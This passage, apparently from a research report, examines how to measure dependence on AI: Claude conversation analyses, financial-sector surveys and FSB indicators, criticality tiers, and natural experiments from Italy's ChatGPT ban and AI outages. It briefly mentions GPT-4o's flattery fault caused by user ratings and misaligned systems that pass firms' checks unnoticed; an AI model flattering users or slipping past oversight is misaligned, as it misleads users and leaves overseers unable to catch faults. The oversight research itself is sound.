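*Who's in Charge?* comes closest to measuring individual dependence from conversations. Its four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on several scales, including this one for "reliance and dependency":

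| Level | What the conversation suggests about the user |
|---|---|
| None | Uses AI as one resource among many and functions normally without it |
| Mild | Checks it habitually or feels uncomfortable without it, but copes |
| Moderate | Has difficulty functioning without it, is distressed when it is unavailable and takes many problems to it |
| Severe | Cannot function without it |

Severe reliance was rare, appearing in more than one in 10,000 conversations but fewer than one in 300. Severe vulnerability, the most common severe risk factor, appeared in roughly one in 300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the paper's example, the range for severe reliance is between 10,000 and about 330,000 a day. These figures count conversations, not people. Heavy users have more conversations, which raises the count, but they may mention their dependence in only a few of them, which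 lowers it.

The researchers treated reliance as a condition that might make other harms more likely. They mainly looked for users forming distorted beliefs or letting the AI make their moral judgements or personal decisions. Conversations with more severe reliance more often had moderate or severe potential for these harms, and more often showed signs that the harm had happened. Overall, 0.048% of conversations showed a user adopting a distorted belief and acting on it, or giving other evidence of having been misled. Another 0.018% showed users taking actions that didn't fit their own values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably underestimates, because a person who regrets following the advice has no particular reason to return and tell the chatbot.

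Personal subjects were much riskier than technical ones. The potential for harm was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of use. Users gave the conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more thumbs-up ratings than average, which suggests that we can't rely on users to report such problems. The same kind of rating helped to cause the fault in GPT-4o.

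Between late 2024 and late 2025, the potential for harm seemed to become more common in conversations that users gave feedback on. The researchers don't know why. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

The scale misses most of the dependence that would matter in an infrastructure failure. It detects people who show their dependence in what they write, and few programmers tell Claude that they couldn't finish a project without it. The first step also screens out purely technical work, so a grid operator with no fallback would either be excluded or get a rating of "none". The paper's definition of disempowerment doesn't cover such cases either. The paper argues that people who lose the ability to navigate by the stars once they have GPS aren't disempowered, but they still depend on GPS.

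The accuracy of the labels is also uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". In a test, the screening step missed just over 10% of the relevant conversations. Claude was also rating conversations with Claude, so if it tends to treat flattery as kindness when talking to users, it could make the same mistake when rating. The comparison with human ratings would reveal large errors of this kind but might miss rare ones.

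### What questionnaires add

Psychologists can ask people about their dependence on chatbots, using questionnaires similar to older ones about smartphones and the internet. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements such as "I feel uneasy when I can't use it", and researchers add up the ratings. A questionnaire can cover every AI product a person uses, and it can reach a programmer who would never mention their dependence to Claude. Giving it to the same people again shows whether they are becoming more attached.

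A questionnaire that scores people's reliance on AI can't establish whether they could do the work without it, because they may not know. Somebody who hasn't written a report unaided for two years can only guess how it would go. A high score can also mean that a person has found a good tool and sensibly uses it a lot. Researchers would need to compare the scores with how people perform without the tool before they could say which score counts as dependence.

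The survey in the June Economic Index has the same problem. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their conversations and found that 68% said they learned more with AI. People who delegated a lot were as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic points out that skills can erode while people report learning more, so this finding doesn't rule out that delegation erodes skills. The sample was also unrepresentative. Computer and mathematical jobs made up about 30% of it, compared with 4% of American employment, and only 12% of respondents were women.

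Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) uses a much better sample. Working with Denmark's statistics office, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. About 40% of workers had used a chatbot for work even where employers did nothing to promote it, and 7% did so daily. Where employers encouraged use, bought a chatbot and trained staff, the figures were 93% and 28%. The survey predates most of the agents, so the levels are surely out of date, but it shows how much use an inventory of company software would miss.

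Chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Employment statistics would therefore not have shown that work was changing. Yet 85% of users said they had put the time they saved into other tasks. If the AI fails, a worker who has filled a saved hour a day with new duties can't return to the old method without dropping something, even if they remember that method perfectly.

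### Why activity is a poor guide to consequences

Most usage statistics count activity, such as messages, tokens or hours. These counts can be a very poor estimate of the first quantity in the harm calculation, the number of outputs that people act on, as Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) show in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of their use of AI tools. They then compared developers who adopted a tool with similar ones who hadn't.

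Autocomplete tools, which suggest the next few words or lines of code, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) on GitHub by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, or versions issued to users, rose by only 30%. Four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

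So the first quantity could be 2.8 times what it was, 1.3 times or unchanged, depending on whether an analyst counts commits, releases or use by the public. Releases and public use are better measures for a fault that harms the people who run the software, but they could also understate the danger. One faulty commit to a program that millions of people already use can do more damage than faults in a thousand new apps that nobody opens, and a count of releases gives widely used programs no extra weight.

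Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean not at all. Extra AI output therefore has to wait for people to decide what to build, review the code and release it. If much of that human work is review, it is also how people catch errors. A company that automated the review would ship more and might well let more faults through, with no change in the number of commits.

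Token counts can mislead even more. Johnston and colleagues report that the median OpenAI researcher's token use grew more than 50-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, though the amount of research they did presumably did not. A high token count also doesn't mean high stakes. In the June Economic Index, conversations on pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those on statistical assistants' tasks. An overseer who ranked occupations by tokens would put pharmacists near the bottom, even though a short wrong answer about a drug interaction can be dangerous.

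Activity data are better at showing when a failure would do the most damage. Anthropic now samples conversations every hour, and on 14 April 2026, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A three-day fault in Claude's tax advice would have done far more damage that week than in mid-May, a difference that an annual average would hide.

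### What the data leave out

The largest gap in usage data is that they don't show what people do with an answer. A user may copy it into a contract, ignore it or ask a colleague, and the log looks the same in each case. Logs of AI agents are somewhat more informative because the company can see which files an agent changed, but it usually can't see whether anybody used those files.

Usage data show even less about whether people check AI's answers. One indirect clue is whether users ask about subjects they know. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, found that 16.8% of work messages to ChatGPT concerned tasks that belong to an occupation other than the user's. The figure was 43.5% after excluding general tasks that many jobs share. A marketing manager who asks for legal wording is probably less able to spot a mistake than a lawyer would be, but finding out whether users catch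 errors requires experiments rather than logs.

Use through other companies' products is mostly missing too. Software firms send requests to a model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The Economic Index includes API traffic sent directly to Anthropic, but not traffic that passes through other companies' cloud services. Even with direct traffic, Anthropic sees the software's requests and may know nothing about the people affected by the answers. The hospital whose appointment system runs on another company's model would at best appear as a small part of a software company's traffic.

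The use of open-weight models is the hardest to measure. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers, so no AI company receives the conversations. Hospitals, banks and government departments have good reason to do this, because it keeps confidential data on their own systems. Usage data may therefore be least complete in some of the places where a subtle fault would do the most harm.

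## How deeply is AI built into critical services?

Regulators can ask institutions that run critical services for information about their AI that chat logs don't contain, such as which service it supports and whether anyone could do the work without it. Financial regulators have asked in the most detail. Their data mainly help estimate two quantities in the harm calculation, the damage per error and the time it takes to replace a faulty system.

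### What British financial firms report

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British financial firms, published their fourth survey of AI on 26 October 2026, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Firms listed their AI systems and rated the *materiality* of each, meaning how much it matters to the business. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) give the main results:

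| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of all AI systems that come from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Share of all AI systems with high materiality | 16% | 7% |
| Share of high-materiality systems that come from third parties | 35% | 53% |

The number of high-materiality systems rose, even though the third row seems to show AI moving away from critical work. Both can be true only if the total number of systems more than doubled, so firms were adding minor systems much faster than important ones. The number of high-materiality systems from outside suppliers must have grown by at least about half.

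The same percentages imply that third-party AI systems are now nearly twice as likely to be important as those firms build themselves. In 2024, about 17% of third-party systems and about 16% of in-house ones had high materiality. By 2026, the figures were roughly 10% and 5%. Firms may be buying AI for more of their central functions or building many small tools in-house, but the published percentages aren't enough to tell which.

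Only 196 firms answered the survey. It was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) noted while it was open, so firms with an interest in AI may have been more likely to take part. The regulators warned against comparing years directly because the respondents and the scope had changed. Some of the apparent growth could come from different firms answering.

The systems are also unevenly spread across firms. Ten firms reported 43% of them, while almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer systems each. Any figure based on the number of systems, including the 53%, depends heavily on a few firms. Counting firms instead gives a small insurer the same weight as a national bank.

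### Autonomy and understanding

Only 105 of the firms completed the full survey, which included the questions about AI agents. Of these, 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for some actions but not others. Just 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, which start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, making payments or approving outcomes for customers within a year.

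So people in British finance still mostly decide whether to act on what an AI recommends. This limits the damage an agent can do in the few minutes before anyone can step in. It gives less protection against subtle misbehaviour, because a person may approve bad advice. The survey doesn't measure how often people reject an agent's recommendations.

Firms also understand bought systems much less well than their own. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI they had developed internally, but only 24% claimed it for third-party AI, where 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. A contract can settle who pays after a failure, but it doesn't help a bank notice that a model's assessments of loan applications have started to go wrong. Written policies don't help with that either. According to DIGIT, 94% of firms in the full survey had AI policies or standards,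 but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

These answers are the survey's most worrying findings about silent faults. Third parties now supply most of the AI that firms consider important, and few firms know those systems well. Firms that know a system poorly tend to miss a larger share of its errors and take longer to find the fault. Firms seem aware of the problem, since 40% rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern today, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

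Surveys from elsewhere suggest that reliance on outside models is normal. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63% of financial firms used internal workflows that run on external foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models. OpenAI supplied 76% of firms, Google 57% and Anthropic 35%. Since these add up to more than 100%, many firms must use more than one provider. This would reduce the risk from a failure if one model could take over another's work, but a bank may well use one to write code and another to answer customers, with no plan to swap them.

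Many firms can also use AI without relying on it heavily. Burges Salmon, summarising a global survey, reports that about 80% of financial firms are adopting AI, but with a significant gap between those still experimenting and those that have integrated it across the institution. Measuring dependence mainly requires distinguishing between these groups, which a single adoption figure does not do.

### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

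The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes six main indicators of dependence on third-party AI:

| Indicator | What it captures | Where the data would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms' AI applications that third parties provide | How far the sector relies on outside AI | Surveys of firms |
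| Serious incidents that affect third-party AI services | Dependence turning into actual losses | Firms' notifications to regulators |
| Registers of critical AI services and their providers | Which AI matters most, and weak points in its supply chain | Information that supervisors collect from firms |
| Number of critical AI services that depend on one provider, or on closely connected ones | Concentration | Counts from the registers |
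| Number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations use third-party AI | The danger to the financial system as a whole | Firms' reports, combined with regulatory data |
| Relative cost and performance of widely used AI services | Substitutability | Public rankings of models, providers' websites and published tests |

The *share of applications*, such as the British figure of 39%, is the easiest measure to collect. It gives a tool for booking meeting rooms the same weight as one for approving mortgages. Firms also classify their systems inconsistently. When banks modify an outside company's model, some call the result third-party and others call it internally developed, so the true share that depends on outside models could be well above 39%.

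*Incident notifications* record what happened, so they are stronger evidence than estimates of what might happen. But firms can only report incidents they have noticed, so the indicator would work well for outages and badly for subtle misbehaviour. A year without notifications could mean either that the AI worked or that nobody was checking it.

*Registers* are the most useful of the six. They list critical systems by name, including those used by groups too small to stand out in AI companies' usage data. But firms have to know what they depend on, and AI is often built into ordinary software, as with the hospital whose appointment system runs on another company's model. A longer list of indicators from the Financial Stability Board addresses this by adding the share of all purchased business applications that rely on AI. A firm would have to get that information from its software suppliers,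 who may need to ask their own suppliers.

Once the registers exist, authorities can find the *number of critical services per provider* by counting. Until then, they rely on rougher figures. In the 2024 British survey, firms named their main model providers, and the top three accounted for 44% of mentions, up from 18% in 2022. This shows that concentration is growing, but not how many of those relationships support critical services. Concentration matters most if the models make the same errors everywhere at once, which is a separate question from how many firms use them.

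The *number of systemically important institutions* covers banks and other firms whose failure would endanger the rest of the system. A bank with one AI-dependent critical operation counts the same as a bank with fifty. The longer list adds the share of the sector's assets that such firms hold, which at least accounts for their size.

*Cost and performance* is the weakest indicator. Two models can have the same price and nearly the same test scores, yet a bank may still need months to move from one to the other because it has to rewrite instructions, repeat its validation and retrain staff. The Financial Stability Board's longer list includes a much better measure, estimates of switching costs and switching time. The time estimate would go directly into the harm calculation as part of the days until a faulty system is replaced. Unlike the rankings, however, this measure isn't available to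 the public, and the Financial Stability Board found little evidence that authorities were evaluating substitutability in any depth.

### Why criticality is hard to survey

In early 2025, the Financial Stability Board asked its members how they monitored AI, and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. A large majority of respondents collected data on adoption, but only a few asked how critical the AI was, and those few mostly relied on firms' own ratings.

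The report concludes that surveys alone may be insufficient for assessing criticality. Assessors need to understand in detail how the AI interacts with a firm's operations, which a tick-box answer can't convey. They also need to know which providers, models and training data the rest of the sector depends on, and no single firm has that information.

Criticality also changes with a firm's business, its volume of use and the available substitutes, so the Financial Stability Board advises reassessing it periodically. Yet fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year, and none did so more often. The British survey comes out every two years. Banks probably change more slowly than OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams did, but their use of AI can still change a lot between surveys.

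Data can be collected more often if the questions are simple. The US Census Bureau publishes its Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks, with one question on whether a firm uses AI to produce goods or services and another on whether it plans to within six months. Neither question covers how critical the AI is. Some authorities suggested cutting surveys of financial firms down to a few valuable questions, which would make regular collection easier. Two good questions would be how long the firm could keep a service running without its AI and when it last tried, which is harder to guess.

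None of the six indicators would detect a model with a subtle fault. The Financial Stability Board discusses misaligned AI systems, whose aims or outputs diverge from what their developers or users intended, but says specific indicators for them are still hard to identify. It tentatively suggests monitoring the share of critical AI systems that firms have not calibrated to stay within legal, regulatory and ethical boundaries. A firm could count the systems it has never checked, but not the misaligned systems that passed its checks, so at best the number would show where a fault could go unnoticed.

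### Sorting one firm's systems

A register is only as good as the judgements that go into it. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, sets out a procedure for making them. It builds on British rules that require financial firms to identify their important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, which is the most disruption the service can be allowed to suffer. The procedure has five steps:

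1. List every AI component that each important service relies on, including components inside purchased products.
2. Sort the components by criticality and substitutability.
3. Extend the impact tolerance to cover wrong output as well as downtime.
4. Provide a fallback, staff it and rehearse it.
5. Add up the dependencies on each provider across all services.

For the second step, Shelby divides components into three classes. A component is *substitutable* if another model or provider could replace it with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. It is *degradable* if the service could switch to a reduced or non-AI method, such as manual work or simple rules, without exceeding the impact tolerance. It is *irreducible* if there is no workable fallback. Combining these classes with high or low criticality gives four tiers:

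| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, get assurance from the provider, plan an exit and try to create a fallback |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Maintain the fallback and rehearse it regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Watch for the component spreading into critical work |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring |

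In one of Shelby's examples, a bank's payments service used to check transactions for suspicious activity with a rules engine, a program that applies fixed rules, but now uses a machine-learning model. The first step is to add this model to the register. This is harder than it sounds because project teams often add AI to a process without telling whoever keeps the register.

In the second step, criticality is high, so the tier depends on what happened to the old rules engine. If the bank has scrapped it and has no other method, the model is irreducible and belongs in Tier 1. If staff have kept the rules up to date and could switch back in time, the model belongs in Tier 2. The model, its accuracy and the number of payments it checks are the same in both cases.

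The third step deals with errors. Suppose criminals change their methods and the model gradually misses more of their transactions. It still processes every payment on time, so the bank's uptime monitoring shows nothing wrong. Shelby recommends testing the output against cases with known answers and deciding in advance what error rate counts as a failure. The bank might insert 200 known suspicious transactions a week and treat the service as failed if the model flags fewer than 170 of them. These numbers are invented, and choosing the real threshold would be difficult because a strict one would trigger the fallback too often.

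In the fourth step, the bank would rebuild a set of rules, assign people to maintain it and practise running payments on it. Shelby argues that a fallback gives no protection if it is only documented. The usual example is human oversight, which firms often name as their protection against AI failure even when they have moved the people elsewhere or let their skills decline. In the fifth step, the bank would check whether the model's provider also supplies the bank's customer-service assistant or document analysis, because a provider can be critical to the bank even if none of its products is critical alone.

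### What the tiers leave out

The paper has no data and its examples are invented, so nobody can yet say how many real systems would fall into each tier or whether two assessors would agree. Shelby acknowledges that the categories are coarse and suggests a numerical score for substitutability. A natural choice would be the ratio from business impact analysis, which is recovery time divided by the longest interruption the activity can tolerate. A ratio below 1 means the component has a workable fallback, and a ratio of 18, as in the radiology example, means it is irreducible in practice. A score would also show a fallback getting worse before it fails, whereas a component stays in Tier 2 until it drops into Tier 1.

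Such a drop can happen without any change to the AI. In another of Shelby's examples, a customer-service assistant is in Tier 2 because the firm still has a contact centre that could handle all the calls. Each time the firm cuts costs at the contact centre, the assistant moves closer to Tier 1. A regulator who collected data only on AI systems would miss this, so a useful register also has to record the fallback's staffing.

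The tiers are better suited to outages than to subtle faults, because substitutability affects how long a firm needs to replace a system but not how long it takes to notice a fault. Suppose a firm could replace a Tier 2 system in one day but would take 90 days to notice a fault in it. Its Tier 1 system would take 30 days to replace, but regular tests would reveal a fault in two days. If the firm leaves each system running until the replacement is ready, the Tier 2 system gives bad output for 91 days and the Tier 1 system for 32. If both do equal harm each day, the Tier 2 system does almost three times the damage despite being in the safer tier. An overseer using the tiers to decide where to look for subtle errors would also need to consider detection time, which the third step could supply.

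That step is hardest for external models. A bank can closely observe a model it hosts, but one hosted by another company is opaque to it, and Shelby notes that the version may change without notice. The British survey suggests that this difficulty is common among important systems, since more than half of them come from third parties.

According to Shelby, in many firms one group checks whether AI is accurate and fair while another plans how to keep services running, and the two rarely share a register. The first group may know that a model's accuracy is slipping without knowing which services depend on it, while the second knows the services but treats the model as healthy as long as it responds. This division makes it hard to estimate the harm from a silent fault, which requires knowing both how accurate the model is and which services depend on it.

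### Health care, energy, government and software

The financial figures don't carry over to other sectors. A hospital differs from a bank in its tolerance for error, staff, suppliers and regulator. But the distinction between counting AI systems and measuring dependence on them applies everywhere, and helps in judging what official sources outside finance can contribute.

The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices that it has authorised for sale. The list doesn't show how many hospitals use each device or whether doctors could do the same work without it. It also covers only what counts as a medical device, so it would miss a general chatbot that a doctor consults between appointments. To measure dependence, a health regulator would have to ask hospitals the questions in Shelby's procedure about each service.

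The yes-or-no question in the American business survey cannot distinguish a power company that uses AI to write its newsletter from one that uses it to route electricity. The Financial Stability Board adds that including many small firms in such a survey can obscure how much the large ones use AI. This is a particular problem for electricity, where a single control room can serve millions of people. A register of critical AI components would distinguish newsletter writing from grid control, and it could record whether operators still practise running the grid without AI.

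Government comes closer to having such a register. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses and mark those they consider high-impact, a judgement of criticality much like a bank's rating of materiality. The inventories leave out the military and intelligence agencies, where some of the most critical uses are likely to be. They also share the British survey's weakness, because the organisation that wants to use a system also rates it.

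Software has better activity data than any other sector, thanks to public code repositories and the records of coding tools. But it is hard to classify in a register, because programmers use AI to build things that other people depend on. In the British survey, operations and IT accounted for about 31% of AI systems in 2026, up from around 22% two years earlier, and coding agents were among the most widely used kinds of agent. A bank could reasonably give a coding assistant a low materiality rating, because its programmers could work without it for a week. But if the assistant introduces a subtle error into the payments software, the error remains after the bank switches the assistant off. The seriousness of that error depends on the materiality of payments, not of the assistant, so a register would need to record which critical systems contain code that the assistant wrote.

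## What happens when an AI system is taken away?

The most direct way to find out whether people have a fallback is to take the AI away and watch what they do. Researchers have used several bans and outages as natural experiments of this kind. The results provide evidence about how long it takes to replace a faulty system, which is one part of the harm calculation.

### Losing access without choosing to

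Workers who use AI differ from workers who don't, so comparing the two groups is weak evidence of what would happen if the users lost it. The users may have been more skilled or motivated to begin with, or their projects may have needed AI more. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sudden loss of access largely avoids this problem because it affects everyone at the same time. Economists call this a natural experiment, an event that nobody in the study chose and that cuts off one group but not a similar one.

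The usual calculation is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the unaffected group)

Suppose that Italian programmers' weekly output falls from 100 units to 97 during a ban, while French programmers' output rises from 100 to 103. The French figure suggests that Italian output would also have risen to 103 without the ban, so the estimated effect is a loss of 6 units, rather than the 3 found by looking only at Italy. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the ban, and researchers usually check whether they did so before it.

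The estimate is an average over everyone in the affected group, including people who never used the AI. If a quarter of the Italian programmers used it, a 6% average loss across the group would mean an average loss of 24% among those who did.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded. Two research teams compared programmers on GitHub in Italy with those in nearby countries and got different results.

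| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Main window | Two working days before the ban and two after it began | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Measure of output | Whether a user did any productive work that day | New projects, saved code changes and proposed changes |
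| Overall effect of the ban | About 5% more likely to produce something | 6.4% less output |
| Less experienced users | About 10% more likely to produce something | Largest loss of output |

In the first two days without ChatGPT, beginners seemed to do better, and the quality of their work improved. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the chatbot had been giving them code that didn't run or took a long time to debug. Experienced users' overall output hardly changed, but over a slightly longer period they closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes), which suggests they had been using ChatGPT mainly for debugging.

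The ban did more harm over four weeks. Users took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, and when ChatGPT came back they reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more. The two studies measure different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. A beginner could easily write more code at first because they no longer have to struggle with ChatGPT's code, then get stuck the following week without its help. The beginners' gain had already begun to shrink within days. I would put more weight on the longer study, because software projects take weeks and a two-day window mostly captures people finishing what they had already started.

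Both studies are weak evidence about dependence today, because ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began and every programmer in the sample had recently worked without it. People could also get around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians did so with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, but Bonabi and colleagues conclude from their own checks that such workarounds and rival models made little difference to their estimates.

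### Outages and trading

Outages offer a more repeatable test because they happen often. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao used ChatGPT outages to study the stock market. Trading volume fell during the outages, especially for companies that had just released news. Prices also moved less, as one would expect if some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news and held off trading without it. This shows that investors relied on ChatGPT, but delaying a trade by two hours may cost them nothing.

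A larger study separates dependence on AI to build something from dependence on AI to run it. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled a registry of 5,868 outage incidents since January 2025 at 30 providers of AI and related computing services, and compared it with records from Ethereum, a blockchain on which people run small programs called contracts. Some contracts are trading bots, which may, for example, exploit price differences between exchanges. Because the blockchain is public, anyone can see when a trader releases a new bot and when existing bots trade.

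Wu estimated what an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI does to the number of accounts that release new trading code. A ratio of 1 means the usual level, after allowing for the weekday and the month:

| Day | Ratio to usual level | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
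| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

About a third of the releases stalled on the day the AI failed. Wu attributes the second dip to code that was at an earlier stage at the time and would otherwise have been ready two days later. By the third day traders seem to have started catching up, though the interval for that day includes no change. Over the four days there were about 15% fewer releases than usual, but the interval runs from 31% to almost zero, so the traders may eventually have made up most of the loss.

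Bots that were already running kept trading during outages. Arbitrage bots, which exploit price differences, traded at 0.99 times their usual rate, and at 1.00 times on a second blockchain, Base, across 26 million trades. The same traders also kept releasing contracts unrelated to trading at close to the normal rate, which makes it less likely that something else had interrupted their work. Liquidations, in which bots repay part of a failing loan in return for the borrower's collateral at a discount, were an exception, running at between a quarter and a half of their usual rate. They come in bursts when prices move, so the drop could be a coincidence of timing, but Wu leaves this unresolved.

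The bots kept going because they can't be consulting a large language model as they trade. They have to decide within milliseconds, and a call to a model takes seconds. An outage therefore measures only one kind of dependence, which is dependence on live access to a model. Judging the traders' dependence by whether trading stopped would put it at zero, even if an AI model had written the bots and its errors were still in their code.

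The blockchain doesn't record who uses which AI tool, so the study infers AI use from the timing. The inference seems sound to me because the dip appeared under five different ways of identifying the traders.

### How often AI services fail

Wu's registry records disruptions of an hour or more to the services that 17 AI developers offer programmers. Between January 2025 and mid-October 2026, at least one developer had such a disruption during 14% of all hours. The average disruption lasted 3.6 hours. Companies gave no cause in 95% of their status reports. Among disruptions with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud provider that the AI company depended on, 20% from a new release or settings change, and 19% from too much demand.

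Two failures at OpenAI illustrate the first two causes. On 23 July 2026, faulty network maintenance at an infrastructure provider cut off traffic to one region, according to OpenAI (2026). As service began to recover, the provider's automatic protection against cyberattacks caused a second disruption. The outage lasted nearly seven hours in total. Two days later, an incompatible settings update broke the internal service that handles logins and other functions. Service was interrupted twice that day, for 51 and 34 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).

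Users' complaints suggest that disruption is becoming more common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.72 million reports from American users between January 2025 and mid-April 2026 by Ookla, which owns the outage-reporting site Downdetector. Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

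Claude accounted for 39 of those 51, so 43% of the days in the quarter were "high-signal" days for Claude, too many for the threshold to be identifying exceptional days. This is probably because Ookla used one median for the whole period, and Claude had almost no reports before July 2025, when it had far fewer users. The same fault produces far more complaints when a service has far more users. ChatGPT, which already had a huge audience, had only two such days that quarter, and its median number of reports was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier. The rise from six to 51 therefore partly reflects greater use. It is better evidence that more people now notice when Claude stops working than that AI services have become eight times less reliable.

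### The outage of 3 September 2026

Most failures affect one company, so its customers can switch to another. On 3 September 2026, three of the main alternatives failed on the same morning. Walker noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. These are the times in California, as given by Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*:

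| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 8:17 for the first fault, with more errors later | A routing error |

The length of the overlap depends on when ChatGPT's trouble ended. Going by OpenAI's statement about the routing error, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were down together for 34 minutes. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and got 93 minutes. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google reported no outage, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching event in Google's public service history.

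It is still unclear whether the failures had a common cause. The big cloud companies reported no trouble that morning. Claude and Grok began failing within a few minutes of each other. In May, Anthropic, which makes Claude, had agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre belonging to Grok's owner, and after the outage that owner apologised to its "impacted compute partners". A shared cause for those two is therefore quite likely, but neither company has confirmed it. ChatGPT failed more than an hour later. Some users guessed that people locked out of Claude and Grok had switched to it and overloaded it, though OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention this.

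That guess is worth checking. If it's right, a fallback that works when one customer switches can fail when all of them do, just as agency radiologists could run short if every hospital tried to hire them at once. As CircleID points out, whether the failures are connected makes little difference to a company whose only plan is to switch models, because separate failures in the same hour would also leave it without a working model.

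The reported consequences were mild. Programmers lost their chatbots and coding agents for a few hours. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), from Slovenia, remarked that the world had, surprisingly, not stopped, and that people have to write code themselves again when Claude goes down. An analyst quoted by ITPro listed lost revenue, delayed decisions and breached contracts among the things that downtime can cause, but did not count what happened that day. The outage was a fairly gentle test for Californians because it began before most of them were at work and ended by mid-morning. In Europe, it fell in the afternoon.

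### Four days without AI

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do when they can't just wait an hour or two for access to return. The researchers asked heavy users in South Korea to give up language models for four working days. Ten people, most of them students, completed the study. They wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use AI, with a minimum of five entries a day, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

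Much of the work went ahead, but more slowly or less well. One participant stopped polishing English emails to a professor. Another hadn't realised how long it took to find teaching materials without AI and had to rearrange the schedule or work overtime. Several put tasks off until the study ended, and some dropped them altogether. Participants were also reluctant to ask other people for help because they had come to see it as a burden on those people, although some who did ask found it more useful than AI. Participants also reported benefits, including a clearer understanding of their own work and a stronger feeling that it was theirs.

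The participants chose to take part, so the study isn't a natural experiment and probably misses the most dependent people. One student said they would have refused to join if they'd had a coding assignment that week, because they had never done one without ChatGPT. Ten people are also too few to show how common any of these reactions is. But the study shows, as the outage data can't, that a fallback can exist and still produce worse work, such as the unpolished email, which a count of finished tasks would have recorded as a success.

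### Whether people can still do the work

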